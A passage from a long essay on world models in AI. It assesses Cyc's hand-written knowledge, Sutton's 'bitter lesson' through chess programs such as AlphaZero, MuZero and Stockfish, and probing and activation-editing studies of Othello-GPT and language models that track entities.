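Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring, since one good rule can replace a million specific ones. The effort per rule is more informative. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, it was about 12 minutes per axiom in 1995 and 10 minutes per rule in 2019. This figure should have fallen dramatically if Cyc had begun to learn most of its knowledge by reading. The estimate is crude because the staff also wrote software, but in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described people checking every axiom by hand before it went in.

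### Conflicting knowledge

Cyc's builders at first gave each assertion a certainty factor, as in MYCIN, but later stopped. Lenat explains that people know only that these probabilities are high, not their exact values. So they make up numbers like 0.99982 and adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to let one rule override another. This becomes unmanageable when dozens of people do it for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead treats most assertions as true by default. It collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them, if necessary using statements such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B".

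Many apparent conflicts between statements are differences in context. For example, you can usually see other people's noses, but not in total darkness, and you can't usually see their hearts, except during surgery. Cyc therefore puts each assertion into one or more microtheories, which are collections of statements that share assumptions. One microtheory might assume daylight and healthy adults, while another describes a horror story with vampires. The knowledge base can then contain both "you can see people's noses" and "you cannot see anything", because they hold in different microtheories. When Cyc brings a statement from one microtheory into another, it must also bring any assumption that the two don't share. Cyc also has several microtheories of time, each for a different kind of problem.

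This makes it possible to store both statements, but something still has to select the right microtheory for each question. In Lenat's example, a user of an air traffic simulator asks for the destination of Flight 803. The answer depends on whether the user means today's plane, which has just been diverted, or the scheduled route.

Default rules also weaken long arguments. Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc can derive that they are, using rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". Every step is logically valid, but the rules are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a theorem. Lenat's 2019 slides list the validity of 10,000-step proofs as a strength of logic. Such proofs are valid, but they guarantee their conclusions only if their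 premises are true. If an argument uses a hundred premises, each true in 99 percent of cases and independent of the others, all hundred are true together in only about 37 percent of cases.

### Slow inference

CycL can express statements about beliefs, about other statements, and about Cyc's own reasoning. This makes general reasoning in CycL extremely slow, so Cyc stores the same knowledge in several forms and uses specialised reasoners that each do one job quickly. One deals with chains such as "Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States". It works out in advance everything each place is in, so Cyc can answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way with a single look-up. Another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

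A general theorem prover was meant to handle queries that Cyc's specialised reasoners couldn't. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat says that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so his team had switched it off about ten years earlier. The only effect they noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Switching it off was sensible engineering, but one can't claim that Cyc will find every conclusion that follows from its own rules. A user who gets no answer can't tell whether the knowledge is missing or the search failed to find the answer.

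### Romeo and Juliet, and the translation into symbols

The best-known demonstration of Cyc concerns the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*. Some questions about the play need only a text search, such as who wears a mask in Act II. Lenat chose others that require a model of who believes what, and when. One is whether Juliet, as she drinks the potion that makes her seem dead, believes that Romeo will believe she is alive. A list of true facts like the one in STRIPS has no place for this. In a simplified notation, the model needs statements such as:

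`alive(Juliet)`
`believes(Romeo, not alive(Juliet))`
`believes(Juliet, willBelieve(Romeo, alive(Juliet)))`

All three can be true in the same story, because each belief is tied to a person and a time.

Juliet drinks the potion because her parents are about to make her marry Paris, and she doesn't want to. Anyone who drinks it looks dead for a while, and people believe that someone who looks dead is dead. A dead person doesn't have to marry anyone, so her parents will call off the wedding. Another of Cyc's rules, which Lenat quotes in a column for Cognitive World, is that people who want something to be true are more likely to act in ways that bring it about, so Juliet has a reason to drink. The rule about looking dead also explains why the plan fails. The letter explaining the potion never reaches Romeo, so he also believes she is dead and kills himself.

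Marcus calls this an "existence proof that subtle reasoning is possible", and it does show that a program can reach such conclusions once it has the right statements. But people had to write those statements by hand, and a demonstration with chosen questions about one play doesn't show how often Cyc would be right about another. Marcus notes that Cyc has no vision and little ability to read ordinary language, so people have to give it problems in logical form, and few problems come in that form. He suspects that Cyc is brittle because its answers depend on exactly how a situation is mapped onto its symbols. Adding millions of axioms would not fix this, because even valid reasoning from a wrong description can produce wrong answers about the actual situation.

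### Two readings of the record

In a 2015 survey of commonsense reasoning, Davis and Marcus complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and couldn't do. A decade later, Liu concluded in *Cyc*, a long history of the project, that 40 years of work and some 30 million rules had produced no evidence of general intelligence, and that the company's secrecy had made matters worse. Liu also argues that the known commercial uses rely on standard methods that firms such as IBM and Oracle also offer. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception elsewhere as lukewarm, possibly because it was a closed system.

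Cyc's defenders point to its paying customers. WIRED reported that Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its computer systems. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies from requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation).

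According to Lenat's slides, his team had to add about 120,000 items to Cyc for the clinic. He concludes from this that Cyc already had 99.5 percent of the knowledge it needed, but he seems to have compared the additions with the whole knowledge base, most of which has nothing to do with hearts. He has better evidence that Cyc's old general knowledge was useful in a new job, since 95 percent of the 1,879 assertions it used at one stage of a typical case dated from before 2007. But none of these figures shows how many of the patients Cyc found were the right ones, or whether a simpler program would have found them too.

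Lenat and Marcus make a more limited case for what language models might learn from Cyc. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each premise, so a person can find the false one. They suggest that each kind of system could check the other, with a prediction treated as suspect if no logical argument supports it, and a deduction if human writing contains hardly anything like it. In *Doug Lenat 1950–2023*, Marcus doesn't expect anyone to use Cyc as a drop-in replacement for a language model, but he insists that what it set out to do "still must be done". Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) still pursue a comprehensive knowledge resource of this kind in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*.

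The critics seem right that Cyc provides little evidence of reliability. MYCIN at least had a blinded test against doctors, but Cyc, with a vastly larger knowledge base, has no published error rate for everyday questions. Cyc shows that one can inspect every line of a model and still not know how often the system will be right, but this lack of evidence doesn't show that explicit models are unreliable.

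### Where hand-written models work

Hand-written models work very well in closed domains, where a limited set of concepts and rules covers everything that matters for the task. Chess programs, route planners and the physics engines of video games all depend on them. Their input is already in a form the model can use, such as a move, a position on a map or the press of a button, so nobody has to translate a story into logic. People also agree on how to settle whether a rule is right. The chess federation decides how a knight moves, a surveyor can visit a junction, and a video game's programmer decides how objects fall.

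Some domains are more closed than others. Lenat and Marcus list the rules of chess among the few things that are true without exception, but add that they mean today's rules, since a 75-move rule was introduced in 2014. XCON's parts catalogue was complete at any given time, and most of its trouble came from new products. MYCIN covered a narrow field, but a patient could have a problem that no rule about infections covered. Cyc's domain, everyday life, is the most open of the four.

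One of Cyc's clearest successes is in a closed domain. A program called MathCraft uses Cyc to work out why a pupil has made a mistake. For example, a pupil given 11x − 34 = 10 correctly gets to 11x = 44 but then answers 213. MathCraft infers that the pupil subtracted 11 from 44 instead of dividing by it, and also borrowed a ten for no reason, which left a 2 in the tens column and a 13 in the units. Lenat points out that a learning system would struggle here because few examples contain both errors. Separate rules for each error are enough to find the combination, and school arithmetic has few enough steps for people to write those rules down.

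## Sutton's bitter lesson and hand-specified world knowledge

The best-known argument against writing knowledge into machines by hand also starts from chess. Its author, Richard Sutton, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and learns from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back on 70 years of AI and reasons roughly as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so researchers soon have vastly more of it than when they began a project.
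2. General methods, above all search and learning, turn extra computation into better performance.
3. Knowledge that people build in helps at first, but the benefit levels off, and the knowledge then holds back further progress.
4. So researchers should build in methods for discovering knowledge and leave out the knowledge itself.

Sutton draws his evidence from the history of AI research. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and they lost to statistical methods that used less knowledge and more computation. Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs that looked for edges or cylinder-like shapes, and later dropped them for trained networks. Sutton admits that built-in knowledge and general methods "need not run counter to each other", but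 says they tend to in practice, because working on one leaves less time for the other and because researchers get attached to their own approach. So his claim that built-in knowledge holds back progress describes how research has usually gone, and doesn't rule out a program that benefits from both.

Sutton's criticism applies directly to the models Marcus wants. Sutton tells researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", because these belong to an outside world of endless complexity. Marcus asks for a similar list: initial frameworks for time, space and causality. By Sutton's standard, builders should leave out simple ideas about objects such as on(x, y) in the blocks world, as well as the millions more that Cyc's staff spent decades writing down.

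But Sutton objects to people supplying the model, not to models themselves or to models that people can read. In *Richard Sutton*, a conversation published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, Sutton names a "transition model of the world", which predicts the consequences of actions, as one of the four parts of an agent. He thinks the agent should learn it from experience.

### Rules and strategy in chess programs

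A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It tries legal moves, then legal replies, and so on, producing a branching tree of positions. It can rarely follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops partway and estimates how good the positions there are. To do this, it needs knowledge of the rules (which moves are legal, what position each one leads to and when the game is over) and knowledge of strategy (which positions are worth aiming for).

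IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Sutton credits "massive, deep search", and the machine examined about 200 million positions a second, using 480 special chips. But people had also built the rules of chess and knowledge of strategy into those chips. According to design slides from the Hot Chips conference, each chip contained a move generator, and the designers wanted to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, recalls in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that after the 1996 match the team doubled the size of the system but also "added a lot more knowledge about chess". Deep Blue therefore shows that search mattered a great deal, but not that search could have won without hand-written strategy.

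AlphaZero is much better evidence for Sutton. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced hand-written strategy with a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The network's parameters start out random, so the program plays randomly at first. Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't yet tried much. The search then assigns higher probabilities to the moves that did best in these simulations. After each game against itself, training brings the network's expected results closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to those from the search. As the network improves, the search improves too, which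 gives the network better targets to train on.

After training for nine hours on 44 million games, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, then one of the best chess programs. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by evaluating positions better. Stockfish evaluated positions using a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, such as pawn structure and king safety.

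However, Silver and colleagues list "perfect knowledge of the game rules" among the knowledge built into AlphaZero. The program uses the rules to work out the position after each simulated move, to recognise and score the end of a game, and to set the probability of every illegal move to zero.

### What MuZero's learned model predicts

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the rules out of the look-ahead as well. Their program, MuZero, has three learned functions:

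`s₀ = h(recent observations)`
`rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)`
`pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)`

The function h turns recent board positions or video game frames into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action *a*, g predicts the immediate reward *r* and the next hidden state. From any hidden state, f predicts a policy *p* (a probability for each action) and a value *v* (the expected result from there on). To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies g five times, without working out what the board would look like.

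In training, MuZero encodes a position from a game it has already played and feeds its model the next five moves. After each move, it compares its predictions with the reward that followed, the moves its search favored, and the eventual result. This comparison doesn't require the hidden state to match the board. If two positions differ only in a blocked pawn that affects neither the result nor the best move, MuZero can give them the same hidden state without making its predictions less accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such a model stays correct about value even when it is wrong about the full range of observations.

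MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly beat it in Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the real rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

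MuZero reaches superhuman strength without hand-written rules in its look-ahead, which supports Sutton more strongly than anything in his essay. The real game's rules still give it the list of legal moves in the current position and determine who has won. Its look-ahead has no filter for illegal moves, but MuZero learns to assign them low probability because they never occur in the games it trains on.

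*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examines what MuZero's model gets wrong, using versions trained with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. On a small Go board, the pictures stayed accurate for a few simulated moves and were blurry after 20. In Breakout, the ball was missing from the decoded picture, although the program scored about 359 points, close to the 383 of a version without a decoder. The missing ball may be partly due to the decoder. But training with a decoder also encourages the hidden states to preserve the picture, so those of an ordinary MuZero may preserve even less of it. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects many of the model's errors, though very large searches can make play worse.

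*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model could predict the results of playing in ways that MuZero itself doesn't, using Breakout and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The more a way of playing differed from those that had generated the training data, the less accurate the predictions became. This does little harm to MuZero's own play, because its policy steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. But the model is least accurate when an engineer uses it to predict what would happen if the system did something unusual.

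### What Stockfish replaced and what it kept

In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a neural network that could replace the program's hand-written evaluation. In one test of 60,000 games, the version with the network scored 63 percent of the points. Developers removed the old evaluation in 2023. Their note on the change, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, says that it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and that the program scored just under 50 percent of the points in tests without it. They had kept it for three years partly because they hoped it would improve the network or the search, but it never did. It was last used to evaluate lopsided positions quickly, which a second neural network does in Stockfish 16.1.

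This fits Sutton's pattern closely. But Stockfish still uses ordinary code to record the board and generate legal moves.

| Program | Rules used in look-ahead | Judgement of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| AlphaZero | Hand-written | Learned |
| MuZero | Learned, apart from the legal moves in the current position | Learned |
| Stockfish 16.1 | Hand-written | Learned |

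Code can apply the rules of chess perfectly, so a learned version can at best match it. But nobody has a complete description of chess strategy. Having both bishops is usually an advantage, for example, but the size of the advantage depends on the rest of the position. The contrast is even clearer in Go, whose rules are very short. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn their strategy.

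Stockfish's evaluation became harder to interpret when it became a network. ZamChess, in *Bad idea of the community*, reports a complaint that the network is a "blackbox", whereas people could match the parts of the old evaluation to ideas in strategy books. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, another user replied that the old version had never played like a human anyway. Both can be right, since a sum can have readable parts without resembling human thinking. The change did little harm to reliability, because people had only test games to show that even the old evaluation was good. The argument that Stockfish never plays an illegal move depends on the board and the move generator, which the developers kept.

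### Domains without a rulebook

In chess, the rules determine both which moves are legal and what position each move produces. In most other domains, the rules about what is allowed don't determine what will happen. Traffic law determines who may cross a junction, but not whether a lorry will stop in time. A hospital can set a maximum dose for a drug, and a program can block anything above it, much as AlphaZero blocks illegal moves. But that rule doesn't predict what a permitted dose will do to a particular patient. So Stockfish's combination carries over to other domains only in part, because people can often write down what is allowed but rarely everything that will follow.

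Sutton would say that this makes learning more necessary, and he seems right that somebody has to learn the consequences from evidence. He told Patel that working out the results of mathematical assumptions is very different from modelling the physical world, which "has to be learned". But MuZero's way of learning is hard to copy. Its Atari record took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A game can restart after every mistake and always gives the correct score, but a hospital can't practise like that on its patients. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's approach "keeps winning" but asks how far the set of problems it works for extends, a question we can't answer with results from games.

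### Replies to the essay

Rodney Brooks, although a critic of explicit representations himself, rejected Sutton's argument within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that AI still relies on human design, but in different places. Convolutional networks, then the standard networks for labelling images, have a structure that people designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training images and write the labels. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work, and wants researchers to count a system's total cost, including electricity.

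MuZero is a good example of such hidden design. Its builders gave it the last eight positions as input in Go but the last 100 in chess, where the longer history lets it predict draws correctly. They knew the rules about draws and chose the input to suit them, though they didn't write those rules into the model.

Sutton's essay allows for convolution, so the disagreement is about how much to build in. Convolution is an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some kinds of pattern over others when several fit the data. It is a much weaker commitment than a list of objects and their properties. Weak commitments can still matter a lot, as when three inductive biases were enough for a network to recover Newtonian forces. Brooks shows that everyone builds in something, which undermines the most extreme reading of Sutton but doesn't justify a return to hand-written models of everyday life.

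Marcus wants systems that combine learning with explicit models. Stockfish does this and plays superb chess, but MuZero achieved superhuman play without such a combination, so the case for hybrids needs reasons other than playing strength. One is that explicit rules are easier to change. If the chess federation changed how pawns move, a programmer could edit Stockfish's move generator directly, and the program would immediately play legally, though perhaps badly until its network was retrained. MuZero would have to learn the new rule from new games.

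Sutton's later remarks make it harder to use his essay to defend language models. Patel points out that people cite the essay to justify making these models larger. Sutton agrees that the models use massive computation, but adds that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. He also denies that language models have world models, because he thinks they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel objects that predicting the next token is a prediction about what comes next. Sutton replies that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. He agrees with Marcus on this point, although he argues from intuition rather than experiment. He also plays down the lesson, calling it an observation about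 one 70-year period that need not apply to the next.

### From performance to reliability

Sutton's examples concern how well systems do in contests or on average, and don't address rare failures. For example, one program might prescribe the best dose of a drug in 95 percent of cases and a slightly worse dose in the rest, while another prescribes the best dose in 99.9 percent of cases and a fatal dose in the rest. No hospital should prefer the second program, even though it has the better success rate.

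Anyone who concludes from the essay that learned systems will become reliable must also assume that the computation that improves average performance will make these systems dependable under distribution shift and in the worst case, without anyone designing for this. People who expect scale alone to make models trustworthy have to assume something like this. Patel comes close to this assumption when he describes models that once struggled with basic sums and now solve Olympiad problems, and coding agents whose designs keep improving. These examples are good evidence that models now succeed at a wider range of tasks, but they don't show how models fail outside that range.

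Sutton rejects the premise. He told Patel that "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," referring to the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters. If only one solution fits the training data, he says, the procedure will find it. But if several fit, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that works on new cases, so researchers adjust things until they get one that does. Marcus's small network from 1998 failed in this way when it learned to print a final zero instead of copying the last digit. Sutton's claim is probably too strong, since trained networks routinely succeed on new examples from a familiar source, but the MuZero results of He and colleagues support it for unfamiliar situations.

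Sutton and Marcus agree that ordinary training doesn't ensure reliability, but Sutton wants better learning algorithms, while Marcus wants explicit models. Even if more training did make systems reliable under distribution shift, it would not normally give a bound on the worst case. AlphaZero's code sets the probability of illegal moves to zero, so it is as certain to avoid them before training as after.

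## How the state of a world comes to be encoded inside a network

MuZero's builders gave it the current position and trained it to look ahead, whereas a language model is trained only to predict the next token of text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network this way on lists of moves from the board game Othello to find out whether it would form a model of the board. Marcus called this experiment's result the only solid one he had seen.

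### A network that sees only lists of moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black opens with E3, for example, the white disc on E4 turns black. The list of moves contains only "E3", and a disc may change colour many times during a game without its square appearing in the list again. To know which moves are legal, one has to work out these colour changes from the list.

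The network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Each of the 60 playable squares is a token, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, so the only thing to learn was which moves are legal. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. The rate was 5.17 percent for a version trained on a much smaller set of championship games.

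To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another version without any game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. They then tested it on games that included that opening, and its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations encoded the board by training a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. They tried linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, and nonlinear probes, which pass the activations through a small network first. The table gives the error rate for each kind of probe at the layer where it did best.

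| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Probes do better than guessing even on the untrained network, because its random parameters preserve some information about the moves. So a probe's error on the trained network should be compared with its error on the untrained one. Training the network barely helps the linear probe, but it cuts the nonlinear probe's error from about a quarter of the squares to fewer than one in fifty.

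In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell explains why this didn't convince her. The researchers had trained the probe on board states, so the probe itself might have learned to compute the board. If the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could work out the board from that. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which also carries information about the moves. This partly answers the objection, but the untrained network may carry that information in a more scrambled form.

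The activation edits test whether the network's predictions depend on the encoded board. Suppose the probe reads square E6 as white. The researchers adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reads E6 as black, then let the network finish its computation. They start halfway through the network and repeat the change at every later layer, because otherwise the later layers tend to restore the original colour. They then compare the network's predicted moves with the moves that are legal on the edited board, and count the illegal moves it includes and the legal ones it misses.

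The edited network made an average of 0.12 errors across 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, compared with 2.68 if the edit had not changed its predictions. Across 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

This is much stronger evidence than the probe, which could succeed by using information that the network doesn't use in its predictions. The edits changed Othello-GPT's moves to match the rules for the altered board. The results on impossible boards are especially convincing because no training game reached those boards, so the network can't have memorised which moves go with them. But the edits don't show how the network computes the board state, or whether anything else influences its predictions.

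### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding in the same network. Instead of labelling each disc black or white, they labelled it "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly at the best layer, up from 75 percent with the old labels.

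Whether a disc is black depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on whether that player is black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A weighted sum can't combine two facts in this way, so a linear probe for "black" fails even though the network has all the information. The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task because a legal move for either player requires a line of "yours" with "mine" at the far end.

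Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to edit the encoded board. They turned a disc from "yours" into "mine" by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors per position, about as few as with the earlier method. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors. Mitchell found this much more persuasive, since a linear probe is too simple to compute the board itself. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

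Anyone who knows the right labels for the state of a square can now look it up in Othello-GPT almost as easily as in Stockfish's board record. But Li and colleagues knew the rules of Othello and still chose labels that made the board seem much harder to read than it was. Nobody has a complete list of the right labels for a hospital ward.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board and developed very similar internal features for it. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one small network. However, their main measure is how well one model's features can be matched to another's, and two models' features could match even if neither model encoded the board accurately. Their reported accuracy of up to 99 percent is therefore better evidence that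 the models are similar than that any of them encodes the board accurately.

### One algorithm or many local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the whole list of moves, doing much of the computation in parallel. A hand-written Othello program would store the board and update it after each move, much as STRIPS updates its list of facts. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this, because applying the moves one after another would require a layer for each of up to 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers.

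A group of students investigated how it does this in 2024. According to Mitchell, they concluded that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron (a single unit of the network) followed roughly this rule:

`IF A4 was just played AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied`
`THEN mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours"`

The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 may have trapped the discs beside it. It can be wrong if the move to A4 flipped discs along a diagonal but none in the row. Other rules then have to outweigh it. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, the write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes similar rules for flipping discs, each specific to one square, one direction and one number of discs. An ordinary program would use one short loop that works from any square in any direction.

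Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often finds the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. This may be because most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves by then, so a few simple features are enough. Yet editing the board state in the network's activations still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

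The heuristics reading concerns how the network computes the board, and the edits show that the network then uses it, so the two are compatible. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which uses decision trees to search for such heuristics, also describes the network as first updating a board and then predicting legal moves from it. Mitchell doubts that such a board is a world model in her sense, which has to be compressed and easy to adapt to new situations. She compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well with a large collection of circles.

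An experimenter who wants to tell one general algorithm from many local rules needs cases where the two would behave differently. Mitchell suggests a 10×10 board, but Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so it would fail that test either way. A fairer test would keep the normal board and remove from the training data every game in which, say, four discs flip along the top edge, while keeping similar flips elsewhere. A network with a general rule for flipping should still handle the top edge correctly, but one that had to learn a separate rule for each place should not. Leaving out games that open with C5 does not test this, because the remaining games still contain most of the same local patterns. *MetaOthello* (2026) is useful for such experiments because it defines a family of games on the same board by their starting position, their rule for legal moves and their rule for updating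 the board, and researchers can change one of these without changing the others.

Whether the network uses local rules matters for rare failures. If errors are independent, an error rate of 0.01 percent per move means that about one full game in 170 contains an illegal prediction, while a correct Othello program makes none. If the network does use local rules, its errors should cluster in unusual positions where the usual corrections are missing, and testing on typical games would underestimate how often it fails in those positions.

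### From games to ordinary language

Chess is a somewhat harder test, because its state also includes facts such as whether the king has moved. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess games and inferred from the models' mostly legal moves that they kept track of the board, but didn't look for the board in the activations. Their work gave Li and colleagues the idea for the Othello experiment. In 2024, Adam Karvonen used probes to look for the board in the activations of chess-playing language models. Mitchell regards the chess work as evidence similar to that from Othello, although she thinks heuristics may explain the chess results too.

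These networks learn only from games. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied models trained on ordinary text and argued that such models learn "literal world models" of space and time. They produced a map by reading the positions of places from a model's activations. Marcus didn't dispute their results, but he denied that they had found a model of the world. The map put a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic, and it is doubtful whether the language model used it at all. Davis said he would "bet very long odds" that the model would fail his test of using these positions to work out distances. He also complained that longitude on the map runs in a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet.

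The cities in the Atlantic may be the weakest part of this reply, because the error could come from the probe rather than the language model. If the activations leave it uncertain whether a city is in North America or Europe, a probe that keeps its average error low will tend to place the city between them, in the Atlantic. The straight longitude scale may likewise come from the coordinates the researchers chose for the probe.

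The older work Marcus cites gives him a better argument. As early as 2009, researchers had recovered rough maps from text with much simpler methods, because texts that mention Dallas often mention Austin as well. If word statistics alone contain a rough map, then a network that has learned those statistics will contain one too, whether or not it uses the map. Researchers could test whether it does by editing the model's activations to place Newark out at sea and checking whether its answers about distances change to match.

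### Keeping track of objects in stories

A map of cities hardly changes, but many stories depend on where things are now. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) compared language models with people on short stories about somebody tidying a room. In a typical story, a woman puts a pen in a box and then moves a coin from a drawer to a basket. The stories have five levels of difficulty, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

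The researchers used two kinds of question. In the open version, people and models completed a sentence such as "The coin is in the ...". In the other version, people chose between two continuations, only one of which fitted the story, and the researchers checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. The 48 participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 50 percent on a task from that task's results.

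People answered 75.3 percent of the open questions and 79.3 percent of the choice questions correctly. Their accuracy on the open questions fell from 87.2 percent at the easiest level to 65.0 percent at the fourth, the hardest they attempted. On the choice questions, accuracy among the Pythia models rose from 53.5 percent with 70 million parameters, hardly better than guessing, to 89.6 percent with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were almost perfect at every level. Replacing the objects with made-up words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't just guessing from where people usually keep such objects.

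This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can't answer such questions, and GPT-2's answer about the dry cleaning now looks very dated. But the 410 million parameter figure applies only to the choices, and on the open questions the Pythia models did no better than chance. The stories also don't require a stored record of the room. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, you can find the answer by checking where the object ended up in the last event that involves it. They note that a test of outputs can't identify the method a model uses.

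Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside larger models to see how they keep track of objects. Their texts describe the contents of seven numbered boxes, then changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2," and the model must then list the contents of one box. If the model updated a record of every box as it read, a probe should be able to find the location of every object just before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes correctly located objects mentioned in the text less than 30 percent of the time (chance was about 12 percent). Probes that determined only whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90 percent of the time (chance was 50 percent). The model seems to collect the relevant facts when it reaches the question, rather than keep track of every box as it reads.

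A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. Linear probes also failed on Othello-GPT until Nanda and colleagues found better labels, and CodeLlama might encode the contents of the other boxes in a form nobody has looked for. Still, the difference from Othello makes sense, because Othello-GPT had to predict a legal move after every token, and any part of the board might matter. Predicting ordinary text seldom requires a full inventory, and the model can look back at the earlier sentences when a question does come.

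This method has a drawback when something leaves a box. STRIPS would delete only the fact that the jar is in Box 2. Tang and colleagues found that a language model instead attaches a kind of tag to the jar, which makes "jar" a less likely answer for any box. This would probably cause errors if the text mentioned another jar elsewhere. They used the mechanism to predict several new kinds of mistake, then found them in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem. Knowing the mechanism is more useful to an engineer than a high probe score, because it shows where to look for failures that ordinary tests had missed.

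### Encoded but not used

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" in a given context if a probe can read it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. To test for this, they gave models a small world to learn from the prompt alone. They put 16 unrelated words on a 4×4 grid and showed the model a long walk across it, as a list of words in which each one is next to the one before. The model never saw the grid. As the walk went on, the activations for neighbouring words moved closer together. The researchers measured this with a ratio, where *h* stands for the activations for a word:

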